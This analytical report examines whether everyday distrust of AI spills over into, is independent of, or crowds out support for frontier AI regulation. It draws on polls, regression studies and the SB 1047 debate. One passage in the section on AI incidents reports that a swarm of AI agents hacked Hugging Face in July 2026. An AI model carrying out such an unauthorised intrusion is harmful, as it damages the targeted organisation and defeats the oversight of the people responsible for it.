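# Everyday distrust of AI and support for frontier AI regulation

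## The question and the ways it could be answered

Many people distrust artificial intelligence (AI) for everyday reasons. A chatbot has given them bad advice, or they expect software to take over their job, or they do not want a data centre on the edge of town. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill to address a different danger, that the most capable AI systems could help someone kill a great many people or could do damage on that scale by themselves. Everyday complaints may build support for laws of this kind, have no effect on that support, or draw attention away from the laws.

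Everyday distrust means distrust of AI that comes from its ordinary uses and side effects, such as chatbots, hiring tools, deepfakes, job losses and data centres, or from the companies that sell it. Fear of losing one's job is a common form. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of U.S. workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier. A parent whose daughter appears in a fake nude picture that her classmates made with an image generator has a different reason for distrust, which good news about employment would not remove.

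Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass casualties or comparable damage, through misuse or loss of human control, with human extinction as the extreme case. Frontier AI regulation is law that puts duties on the developers of frontier AI to reduce that risk. Two examples are California's SB 1047 of 2024 and SB 53 of 2025. In *The Age of AI Anxiety*, Tran (2025) describes SB 53 as a compromise, with transparency rules, whistleblower protections and a lighter burden on companies than SB 1047 would have imposed.

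### What SB 1047 contained

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power. It would also have covered companies that trained such a model further, if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Most start-ups and university laboratories spend far less than this on training.

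Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy under the developer's control. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for the risk of a "critical harm" and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

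The narrow definition of critical harm covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime, and other harms of similar severity. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could sue for damages and for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the first penalty would have been at most $10 million.

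Layoffs, fake nudes and higher electricity bills are not critical harms under these definitions, so SB 1047 would not have directly helped people who distrust AI because of such things.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting among other things that it singled out the largest models regardless of how they were used (Newsom, 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*). He had signed 17 other AI bills in the previous 30 days, according to a press release from the same day (Office of the Governor of California, 2024, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*). One made it a crime to create and distribute certain sexually explicit fakes of real people, and another set conditions on health insurers' use of AI in reviewing treatment. These laws address everyday distrust of AI, but they are not frontier AI regulation.

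### Three possible relations

Spillover occurs when a person's attitude to one use of AI changes their view of other AI, or of laws about other AI. A patient whose insurer's software has turned down a claim might conclude that companies release AI before it works, and so favour requiring them to test for worse failures. Spillover can also reduce support for frontier regulation. If the same patient uses chatbots that cannot read a train timetable, the idea that similar software might help build a weapon may seem absurd. Tran describes a camp of sceptical experts who take bias, fraud and corporate concentration seriously but regard talk of superintelligence as hypothetical.

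Independence here means that everyday distrust of AI and opinions about frontier AI law do not affect each other, though they may still be correlated. Someone who wants strict rules for banks, airlines and drug companies will probably want them for AI developers too, and may also dislike chatbots, without either opinion causing the other.

Crowding out occurs when attention or political effort that goes to one AI harm reduces what another receives. It depends on those resources being scarce. For example, a committee has a limited number of hearing days, and a voter may write to a legislator only once a year.

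The published debate about crowding out has largely concerned whether worry about AI catastrophe displaces concern about everyday harms, rather than the reverse. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this "Distraction Argument" into premises: that talk of extinction risk shifts political attention to the future, and that this shift takes attention away from harms AI causes now. It finds the argument largely unsupported, since attention to present harms has not fallen. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) found no consistent sign of distraction among individuals in three experiments with 10,800 people. Neither result shows that everyday worries leave concern about catastrophe intact. Participants in the experiments already rated everyday harms as much more likely than catastrophic ones, and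 a settled worry may be hard to displace. Worry about catastrophe is weaker, so a run of stories about deepfakes might displace it more easily.

### Individuals and politics

Each relation can hold among individuals, in what a person believes, and in politics, in what coalitions and legislators do. The answers can differ.

Suppose a deepfake scandal makes voters angrier at AI companies and more favourable to every sort of AI law, including SB 1047. This is spillover among individuals, but the legislature may respond by banning the deepfakes, after which the anger subsides and the frontier bill fails in committee. The political result is then crowding out through a separate concession, meaning a measure that satisfies one group in a coalition and leaves the others' demands unmet. The outcome in California in 2024, when Newsom signed 17 AI bills and vetoed SB 1047, is consistent with crowding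 out. It is equally consistent with independence, because Newsom might have vetoed SB 1047 even if the legislature had sent him no other AI bill.

The reverse combination is also possible. Trade unionists, parents' groups and people who fear loss of control could all back one bill for separate reasons, without any of them changing their minds. Tran hopes for such an "unlikely coalition" and sees a sign of it in the 2025 defeat of a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, which united left-wing Democrats with right-wing populists. The example is suggestive, but passing a frontier law would require the coalition's members to agree on a text, not just to dislike the same measure.

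An experiment on individuals can leave the political question open. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research, argues that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not show how institutions set agendas, distribute funding or direct regulators' attention.

### From attitude to law

Public distrust of AI must pass through several stages to become a statute. A person distrusts AI, then supports a particular rule. The next stage is salience, which is how important people consider an issue compared with other issues, regardless of their opinion on it. Someone who ranks the issue high enough may act by writing to a legislator, giving money or changing their vote. Enactment then depends on legislators and a governor or president.

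An invented example shows how quickly the numbers fall. Take a district with 100,000 adults and a frontier safety bill before the legislature.

| Stage | Share of the previous row | People |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in the district | | 100,000 |
| Distrust AI | 70% | 70,000 |
| Also support the bill when a pollster asks | 80% | 56,000 |
| Also count AI among the issues that decide their vote | 5% | 2,800 |
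| Also write to their legislator about the bill | 10% | 280 |

More than half the district distrusts AI and backs the bill, but about one adult in 360 writes a letter. Those letters could still be enough if nobody writes opposing the bill.

Suppose that 60% of the 30,000 adults who do not distrust AI also support the bill. If distrust accounts for the whole difference, it has raised support from 60% to 80% among the other 70,000, which makes 14,000 extra supporters. At the same rates of salience and action, 70 of them write letters. But distrust might instead leave support unchanged and raise the 5% in the salience row to 10%. The number of letters would then rise from 280 to 560, while a poll on the bill would show no change.

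Falls of this size do happen. *Micromobilization*, a textbook chapter on how people join social movements, describes a study of the Dutch peace movement by Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema in which 74% of the sample opposed the deployment of cruise missiles but only 4% took part in a large demonstration against it. It also reports that among residents near the Three Mile Island nuclear plant who agreed with the aims of a local group formed after the 1979 accident, only 13% took part in its activities. About a quarter of the rest did not know the group existed. Klandermans distinguished persuading people to support a cause from getting them to act on it, and an organisation can do the first without managing the second.

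AI has had low salience as a political issue in the United States. In November 2026, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). A poll reported by Gizmodo ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, although it had risen more in a year than any other. Such rankings may understate concern about AI, since a voter who fears that AI will take their job can reasonably answer "the economy".

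Legislators also act on their own guesses about what voters care about. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Of those staff, 93% included inflation and the cost of living, while 6% included AI or data centres.

A law can also pass without the chain, because experts, companies and advocacy groups can persuade legislators even when there is little public pressure. Reaching the last stage does not guarantee a law either. SB 1047 passed both chambers, but the governor vetoed it.

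### What would count as evidence

The best evidence for spillover among individuals would be a randomised experiment. Researchers would show one group a report about an everyday harm, such as AI rejecting job applicants, show a comparison group nothing about AI, and then ask both groups whether they support a rule like SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Higher support in the first group would be spillover. Interviewing the same people before and after a developer proposes a data centre nearby would be a weaker but more realistic test. In politics, the evidence would have to show that groups that had organised over jobs or data centres lobbied for a frontier bill, or that legislators changed their votes on it under pressure from those groups.

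Testing whether everyday concerns crowd out frontier ones requires a measure in which choosing one means giving up some of the other. A person asked to rate ten worries can give all ten the top score, so ratings may hide competition that would appear if the person had to rank the worries or divide a fixed sum of money among them. In legislatures, researchers would look for a sponsor or committee that dropped a frontier bill because everyday harms had taken its place. A rise in deepfake laws would not be enough by itself to show crowding out, because the frontier bill might have failed anyway.

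It is hard to show that everyday distrust of AI and support for frontier AI regulation are independent, because small studies often miss real effects. Stronger evidence would be an estimate precise enough to rule out any effect large enough to matter. In politics, independence would mean that bills on everyday AI and bills on frontier AI have different sponsors and backers, and that whether one kind passes doesn't help predict whether the other will.

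### Why a poll does not settle it

Many polls find that people dislike AI. In October 2026, for instance, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Many polls also find majority support for safety rules, but these results alone don't show that the two attitudes are linked.

A poll that reports only total distrust and total support cannot show how the two are related. In the invented district, 70% of people distrust AI and 74% support the bill, including the 18,000 supporters who do not distrust AI. Two groups of that size must overlap by at least 44% of the population, even if distrust makes people less likely to support the bill. The overlap would be about 52% if the two attitudes were statistically unrelated, and it is 56% in the example.

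Comparing distrustful and trusting people within one survey is better, but it matters what the questions are about. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries. Those who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to agree that AI requires regulation. Trust in technology firms made no significant difference, which is weak evidence against the idea that dislike of the companies drives demand for rules. But the question was about regulating AI in general, and the more detailed proposals concerned the workplace, policing and warfare. A respondent could want strict limits on police use of facial recognition and have no opinion on shutdown capability.

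The wording of a question or message can also change people's answers, which is called a framing effect. Pollsters found quite different levels of support for SB 1047 depending on how they described it. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) also warn in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of the survey literature, that what "AI" refers to changes, and that what people think about something does not translate directly into what they do.

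Even a clear association between distrust of everyday AI and support for regulation does not show whether the distrust leads to the support. A person may come to distrust chatbots after reading about catastrophic risk, or may hold both views out of a general suspicion of large companies. Statistical models can account for some of these possibilities. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, fitted a Bayesian network, a map of which answers depend on which others, to a German survey of 1,506 people. In this network, support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on whether people thought the planned EU rules were adequate, and on their politics. But the researchers had ruled out some directions of influence in advance. For example, they allowed political leaning to influence views of AI, but not the reverse. The survey questioned each person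 only once, in June 2023, so there are no later answers to check the remaining directions against.

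## Surveys: do people who distrust AI want limits on advanced AI?

Four national polls of American adults in September and October 2026 found widespread unease about AI. Where the pollsters also asked about policy, large majorities wanted more regulation, independent safety standards or human control. The published summaries do not break down support for rules by whether people distrust everyday AI, so readers can only infer indirectly whether the two are related.

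### The autumn 2026 polls

The Quinnipiac University poll is the most useful of the four because it asked the same people about both their distrust of AI and their support for regulation. It surveyed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 34% expected more good than harm, and 13% gave no opinion. It also reports that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Most respondents (86%) supported requiring companies that develop AI systems to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed this.

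The standards question is closer to frontier AI regulation than a question about "regulating AI", because it names the developers and mentions a tradeoff. But it doesn't mention catastrophe or the most capable models. A parent could answer yes only because they want companies to test chatbots before children use them.

Many respondents did have larger dangers in mind. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked to compare two dangers that SB 1047 would have addressed, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so.

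The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. If each group is 80% of adults, at least 60% of adults must belong to both. Most people evidently want both aims pursued, although respondents didn't have to choose between them.

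In a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, published on 21 October, 57% called AI bad for society and 49% called it bad for them personally. In the same poll, 73% saw a "high risk" that the growth of AI would lead to the hacking of secure computer systems, 65% to the elimination of many jobs, and 33% to human extinction (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). The hacking item partly overlaps with the cyberattacks that SB 1047 would have covered, but respondents could have been thinking of online bank accounts or of power grids.

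The University of Southern California surveyed 2,980 people in October through its Understanding America Study. In *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026) report that 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI and 78% said the same about data centres. They call distrust of technology companies a key predictor of wanting regulation, and in support they report that 71% do not trust those companies at all to act in society's interest on data centres. That percentage covers all respondents, so it does not show how much more regulation the distrustful 71% want than the other 29%.

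### How much the Quinnipiac totals reveal

The Quinnipiac totals limit how far support for safety standards could depend on everyday pessimism. In the September results, 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 86% supported independent standards. Even if all the pessimists were supporters, the remaining 33% would have to come from the other 47% of respondents, so at least about 70% of that group supported the standards.

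If a share *D* of people distrust AI and a share *S* support a policy, then support among those who do not distrust AI is at least (*S* − *D*) / (1 − *D*), or zero if that is negative. The table below applies this formula to several of the September results.

| Measure of distrust | Policy | Lowest possible support among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| More harm than good in daily life (53%) | Guardrails are very or somewhat important (91%) | 81% |
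| More harm than good in daily life (53%) | Independent safety standards (86%) | 70% |
| More harm than good in daily life (53%) | Slow down or stop development (77%) | 51% |
| More harm than good in daily life (53%) | Stop until safety can be evaluated (30%) | 0% |
| Little or no trust in AI company leaders (74%) | Independent safety standards (86%) | 46% |

A person therefore doesn't need to expect harm in daily life to support safety standards. At least a third of all adults support them without that expectation. Even if sampling error had shifted both figures by the full margin, so that true pessimism was 56.5% and true support 82.5%, at least about 60% of people who aren't pessimistic would still support standards. Most of the 34% who expect more good than harm support them too. If everyone else did, including all those with no opinion, at least 59% of these optimists would still have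 to support standards to reach the overall level of support.

The limit is weaker for tougher measures. The 30% who want companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety could all be people who expect AI to make their daily lives worse. A campaign for a halt might therefore depend more on everyday distrust than a campaign for safety standards does.

Distrust of companies is also harder to rule out. If everyone who distrusts AI company leaders supports standards, support among the rest could be as low as 46%. The 53% who expected everyday harm and the 74% who distrusted the leaders add up to more than 100%, so every respondent could have held at least one of these views. The 70% figure concerns only the expectation of everyday harm.

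The totals don't show whether pessimists are more likely than other people to support standards. Support among the 53% who are pessimistic could be anywhere from 74% to 100%, so it could be up to 26 points lower or up to 30 points higher than support among everyone else.

### Comparing users, generations and parties

A table comparing support for standards among pessimists and optimists would answer the question directly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports an earlier poll, breaks down the answers by party, sex, education, generation, income and how much people felt they knew about AI, but not by whether they trust it.

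Other pollsters have compared people who use AI with people who don't. If people avoid AI because they distrust it, and distrust makes them support regulation, non-users should support regulation most. In the USC survey, 73% of daily users said the government was doing too little to regulate AI and data centres, as did 77% of weekly users, 78% of monthly users and 84% of people who used AI less often, but only 76% of non-users. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found a more regular pattern in its June and July survey of 1,320 adults, in which 71% of non-users, 70% of light users and 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The eight-point difference between non-users and heavy users is only slightly larger than sampling error alone could produce.

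AI use is a poor measure of distrust. Some people avoid AI because they have no need for it, and others use a chatbot every day because their employer expects them to. In Quinnipiac's March poll, for example, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything.

Comparing age groups is a better test, because young Americans have a noticeably lower opinion of AI. In the ABC poll, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Yet young people don't clearly support regulation more. USC found that 74% of Generation Z and millennials thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, compared with 79% of older people. In a Fox News poll of voters in May 2026, 69% of those under 30 considered regulating AI urgent, compared with 84% of those aged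 65 and over. In the Annenberg survey, adults under 30 were slightly more likely than those 65 and over to say the government was doing "too little" (74% against 70%), but the younger group included only 213 people. If distrust of everyday AI strongly increased support for regulation, young people would probably support it more clearly than older people do. However, they may have other reasons to be wary of regulation that hide the effect.

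Democrats are more likely than Republicans both to distrust AI and to want more regulation. This is consistent with spillover, but the gap in support for regulation is too large for distrust alone to explain. In the ABC poll, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society, a gap of 16 points. In the USC survey, 86% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, a gap of 18 points. If distrust made a person 20 points more likely to want regulation, the 16-point gap in distrust would account for only about 3 of those 18 points.

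One likely reason for the rest is that USC asked about what the government was doing, and Donald Trump was president at the time. A Democrat could answer "too little" partly out of dislike of the administration. When AP-NORC asked instead about the goal of keeping AI under human control, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave it high priority, even though Democrats were 22 points more likely to say AI was developing too fast.

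### Trust in companies and perceived risk

Researchers with access to individual answers can do better than compare groups. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed an online survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023, before SB 1047 existed. The study is still valuable because it measured support for limits on advanced AI specifically.

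The survey measured policy support on two scales, built from agreement with statements, each scored from 1 to 7. The first scale covered slowing AI development through public campaigns and government regulation. The second covered bans on AI that is smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train such AI, and on sentient AI. The ban scale is closer to frontier regulation, although a ban on sentient AI has more to do with the moral status of machines than with catastrophic risk. Average support was above the midpoint of 4 on both scales, at 4.8 for slowing development and 4.7 for bans.

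The researchers then used regression to estimate how support varied with trust, holding age, gender, income, education, race, political orientation and exposure to AI constant. They ran the regression first without a measure of perceived risk, then with one. The coefficients are standardised, so a coefficient of −0.27 means that people one standard deviation higher in trust were 0.27 standard deviations lower in support.

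| Predictor | Slowing, risk left out | Slowing, risk included | Bans, risk left out | Bans, risk included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Perceived risk | | 0.49 | | 0.59 |

On the seven-point scale, the coefficient of −0.27 means a difference of about 0.4 points in support for slowing development, and the coefficient of 0.59 for perceived risk means a difference of almost a full point in support for bans. Adding perceived risk to the model raised the share of variation in support that it explained from 28% to 46% for slowing and from 20% to 46% for bans.

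The row for trust in AI technologies comes closest to measuring everyday distrust, because it combines trust in chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI. People who distrusted these products were more likely to support banning AI that is smarter than humans, even among people who perceived the same level of risk. This is the best direct evidence in these surveys that people who distrust ordinary AI also tend to support limits on advanced AI.

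Distrust of companies was much more weakly linked to support for bans. The coefficient was only −0.11 before the researchers included perceived risk. When they measured trust in government with one question instead of three, the coefficient for companies shrank to −0.07 and lost statistical significance. Someone who thinks AI companies put profit before safety may want the government to slow them down without wanting to ban what they are trying to build.

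The fall in the coefficients means different things depending on whether distrust or perceived risk comes first. If people who distrust a company conclude that its products are dangerous, and therefore support limits, then the analysis that includes perceived risk removes part of the effect of distrust. This would be spillover, and the larger coefficients would be the better guide to its size. But if people first become convinced that advanced AI is dangerous, and as a result both distrust the companies and support limits, the larger coefficients exaggerate the influence of distrust. Bullock and colleagues suggest that trust in companies may matter mostly through its effect on perceived risk, but they acknowledge that their data cannot test what causes what.

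The risk measure averages agreement with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent personally, people in the United States, and future generations. Someone who scores 1 on extinction, 7 on personal harm and 6 on the other two gets an average of 5, the same as someone who scores 5 on all four. The coefficient of 0.59 therefore can't show whether support for bans goes with fear of catastrophe or fear of more ordinary harm.

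However, the answers to the four statements were closely related. The scale's reliability of 0.88 implies an average correlation of roughly 0.65 between pairs of statements. So people who expected AI to harm them personally also tended to think extinction likely. Spillover between the two worries could explain this, but so could a general dislike of technology or a habit of agreeing with survey statements.

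In a larger survey, Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. Their regression also included perceived risk, so their result is best compared with the columns above that include it too. In those columns, trust in companies has no significant link to support for bans and a modest link to support for slowing development, so only the link to slowing differs from their result.

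The question used to measure support probably explains much of this result. Respondents rated their agreement that, generally speaking, "AI requires regulation". A person can trust Google and still agree, as they might trust an airline and want aviation law. It is harder to trust Google and also agree that the government should slow it down.

The measures of trust also differ. Bullock and colleagues asked whether the creators of AI put safety before profit and could control all current and future versions. These questions are partly about danger, so they are more likely to predict support for limits than a question about trust in technology firms. Lundgren and Tallberg also pooled data from Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, and a link that exists among Americans could be too weak elsewhere to appear in the combined result.

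Their December 2025 survey also included an experiment. Respondents chose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals, which differed at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, a gap about four times as large as for either of the other features. The preference for safety was stronger among people who saw AI as risky and its consequences as unpredictable, and among those who expected AI to affect them personally.

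The last of these groups is the most relevant to spillover, because expecting to be affected is an everyday concern. But none of the proposals concerned frontier models, and preferences changed with the setting. Respondents favoured government over company control in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference in the workplace. The experiment also randomised the proposals, not the respondents' attitudes, so it does not show that feeling personally affected makes people favour safety.

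### Does support follow news of AI incidents?

Support for limits on advanced AI may follow news about advanced AI and have little to do with chatbots or jobs. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This and other security breaches added to fears of a catastrophe, according to Claims Journal, and led Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to promise to slow the development of the most advanced models.

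Quinnipiac conducted its two 2026 polls before and after the July hack. It interviewed 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March (margin of error 3.3 points) and asked the same question about daily life as in September. The share expecting more harm than good was 55% in March and 53% in September, while the share expecting more good was 34% both times. Either the incidents did not affect how people expected AI to change their own lives, or something else cancelled out the effect.

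The polls don't show whether support for safety standards rose over those six months, because the March release has no question about independent standards to compare with September's 86%. In March the pollsters asked whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI, and 74% said no. Even a sharp rise in support for standards wouldn't have pointed to the incidents alone. Pessimism about daily life could not have explained it, but another everyday complaint did grow. Opposition to an AI data centre in the respondent's own community rose from 65% to 72%, more than sampling error would normally produce.

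Polls show that a majority already favoured caution before July. In the Fox News poll in May, 80% of voters thought regulation should prioritise protecting the public, and 19% thought it should prioritise promoting innovation. In September, Quinnipiac found that 81% thought safety should come before innovation. The questions and samples differed, but the similar results do not suggest a large shift. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported in October 2025 that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow and heavily regulated development of it. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved it safe. Bullock and colleagues' respondents already leaned towards slowing development and towards bans in 2023.

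In July 2026 the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 adults about rules for the most powerful AI systems, using wording much closer to frontier regulation than Quinnipiac's. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (Verasight, 2026) reports that 89% favoured independent review of such systems before companies deploy them, and 80% favoured giving the federal government the power to block a risky one. Support this high has little room to grow, since even if another incident convinced half of the people who didn't favour independent review, support would rise by less than six points. An incident could do more to raise how important people consider the subject. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, in which 27% thought it likely that AI would lead to human extinction but only 6% placed AI among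 their top two issues.

Comparing figures from different pollsters can create a false trend. In spring, within weeks of each other, Annenberg found 65% saying the government had done "too little" to regulate AI and Quinnipiac found 74% saying "not enough", so the choice of pollster and question alone can produce a nine-point difference. The rise from Annenberg's 68% in June and July to USC's 76% in October could therefore reflect the change of pollster rather than an effect of the Hugging Face hack. Within the Annenberg series, the change from February and March to June and July was three points, too small to distinguish from chance.

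Quinnipiac's polls over a longer period give slightly more support to spillover. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose from 44% to 55%, while the share saying the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%. Both increases came before the Hugging Face hack. Two polls cannot establish whether one increase caused the other, and many other things changed that year. Demand for regulation also rose less than half as much as everyday pessimism.

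### Did concern about losing control halve?

Some people who work on AI safety say that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. They attribute the figures to the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. If they are right, fear of catastrophe fell sharply while everyday complaints were growing, as we would expect if those complaints were crowding it out.

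Seismic's own publications do not support the reported fall in concern. The press release for the survey, Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), does not list the fall among its key findings. The only 67% figure in it is the share of parents who would worry if their child developed a romantic relationship with an AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60% in various polls, and cited Seismic's survey as one of them. Trippenbach and Scala both work for Seismic and were arguing that campaigners should talk less about extinction, so they would have had good reason to mention a sharp fall in concern if their data had shown one.

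Seismic did its fieldwork in a single month, so the higher figure would have to come from an earlier survey. The claim doesn't include the wording of either question, and there is no evidence that pollsters asked the same question both times.

The level of concern about extinction that polls find depends heavily on how the question is worded. In 2026, 73% of Quinnipiac's respondents were concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival, 33% of ABC's saw a high risk of extinction, and 27% of the voters in Jain's poll thought extinction likely. An older YouGov poll of 20,810 adults found 46% very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. Comparing results across these polls is therefore misleading. The difference between YouGov's 46% and Quinnipiac's 73% could be mistaken for a surge in concern, and the difference between Quinnipiac's 73% and ABC's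 33% a month later for a collapse.

Even a single question can produce such a difference, depending on which answers the analyst counts. In July and August 2025, Verasight asked 1,509 Americans how concerned they were about the loss of human oversight in the use of AI. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* (2025) reports that 85% were concerned, including 27% who were only "somewhat" concerned. Without that group the figure is 58%, and 31% were "extremely" concerned.

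## Polls on SB 1047 and the effect of wording

Pollsters asked voters about SB 1047 at least nine times in 2024. Eight of the polls found majority support, and one, for the California Chamber of Commerce, found more opponents than supporters. These polls measure support for frontier AI regulation more directly than questions about "regulating AI" do, because they concern an actual frontier bill. But the results depended heavily on how pollsters described the bill, and no pollster appears to have published separate figures for people who distrust AI or the companies that make it.

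### The polls side by side

Most of the polls came from groups with a position on the bill. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which helped promote the bill, commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that presses lawmakers to act against catastrophic risk, produced the *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) and the *Poll*, from July and early August. The American Prospect, a magazine, reported another AIPI result in late August. *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) reports a national YouGov poll for Economic Security Project Action, another of the bill's backers.

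On the other side, Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024) reported the Chamber's results. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reported a poll that AIPI wrote with an opponent of the bill. USC's *State poll* (2024) reported a survey that neither side sponsored and that political scientists at three California universities conducted.

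| Poll | Dates in 2024 | Sample | Description of the bill | For | Against | For, among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters | Tests and safeguards against catastrophe, with no opposing case | 77% | | |
| AIPI | 9 July | 1,000 Californians | Tests and liability for catastrophe, with arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% | 75% |
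| AIPI | 4–5 August | 1,000 California voters | Arguments from both sides | 65% | 25% | 72% |
| Rosenblatt, for the Chamber of Commerce | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | New agency, fines and lost jobs, with no case in favour | 28% | 46% | 38% |
| AIPI, reported by The American Prospect | Late August | Californians | Tests and liability for catastrophe, with arguments from both sides | 70% | | |
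| YouGov, for Economic Security Project Action | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | Almost the same as Binder's | 78% | 12% | 87% |
| AIPI with Dean Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | List of provisions, then arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% | 71% |
| USC and two other universities | 12–25 September | 1,685 likely California voters | Safety measures for advanced AI | 57% | 15% | 79% |

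The last column leaves out people who were unsure or neutral, which changes the order of the results. The universities' survey found lower support than AIPI's early August poll (57% compared with 65%), but only because more of its respondents took no side. Among people who took a side, support was higher in the universities' survey (79% compared with 72%).

The lack of an undecided group also explains much of the best-known figure, the 80% of voters nationally who wanted Governor Newsom to sign the bill. In the YouGov poll, 78% supported the bill, 12% opposed it and 10% were not sure. The next question was whether Newsom should sign or reject it, and the results show only those two answers, 80% and 20%. When AIPI asked Californians a similar question in July, 52% said he should sign, 14% said he should veto and 34% were not sure. Excluding those who were not sure, 79% wanted him to sign.

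Support for SB 1047 in AIPI's polls grew from 59% in July to 65% in early August and 70% later that month. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who argued for the bill, cited rising support in The Guardian. But opposition also grew between July and early August, from 20% to 25%, so net support (the percentage for minus the percentage against) rose only from 39 to 40 points in that period.

### From plus 39 to minus 18

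Net support was plus 39 in AIPI's July poll and minus 18 in the Chamber's, a difference of 57 points. Sampling error would rarely produce a gap of more than about ten points. Californians are also unlikely to have changed their minds between the polls, because AIPI found plus 40 on 4 and 5 August, shortly before the Chamber's survey began on 9 August.

Respondents to AIPI's July poll read that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken appropriate precautions. They then read that supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that opponents thought that supporters were "fear mongering" and that the bill would harm innovation, create red tape, drive companies out of California and hurt small and open-source developers.

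The Chamber's question about the bill described a new state agency that would determine how AI models could be developed, and small start-ups that might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not carrying out orders from "state bureaucrats". It added that some people expected such rules to take investment and jobs away from California. It did not mention catastrophe, testing or safety. Just before this question, respondents had read an estimate that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in the state within five years, and had rated how important it was for California to lead the industry.

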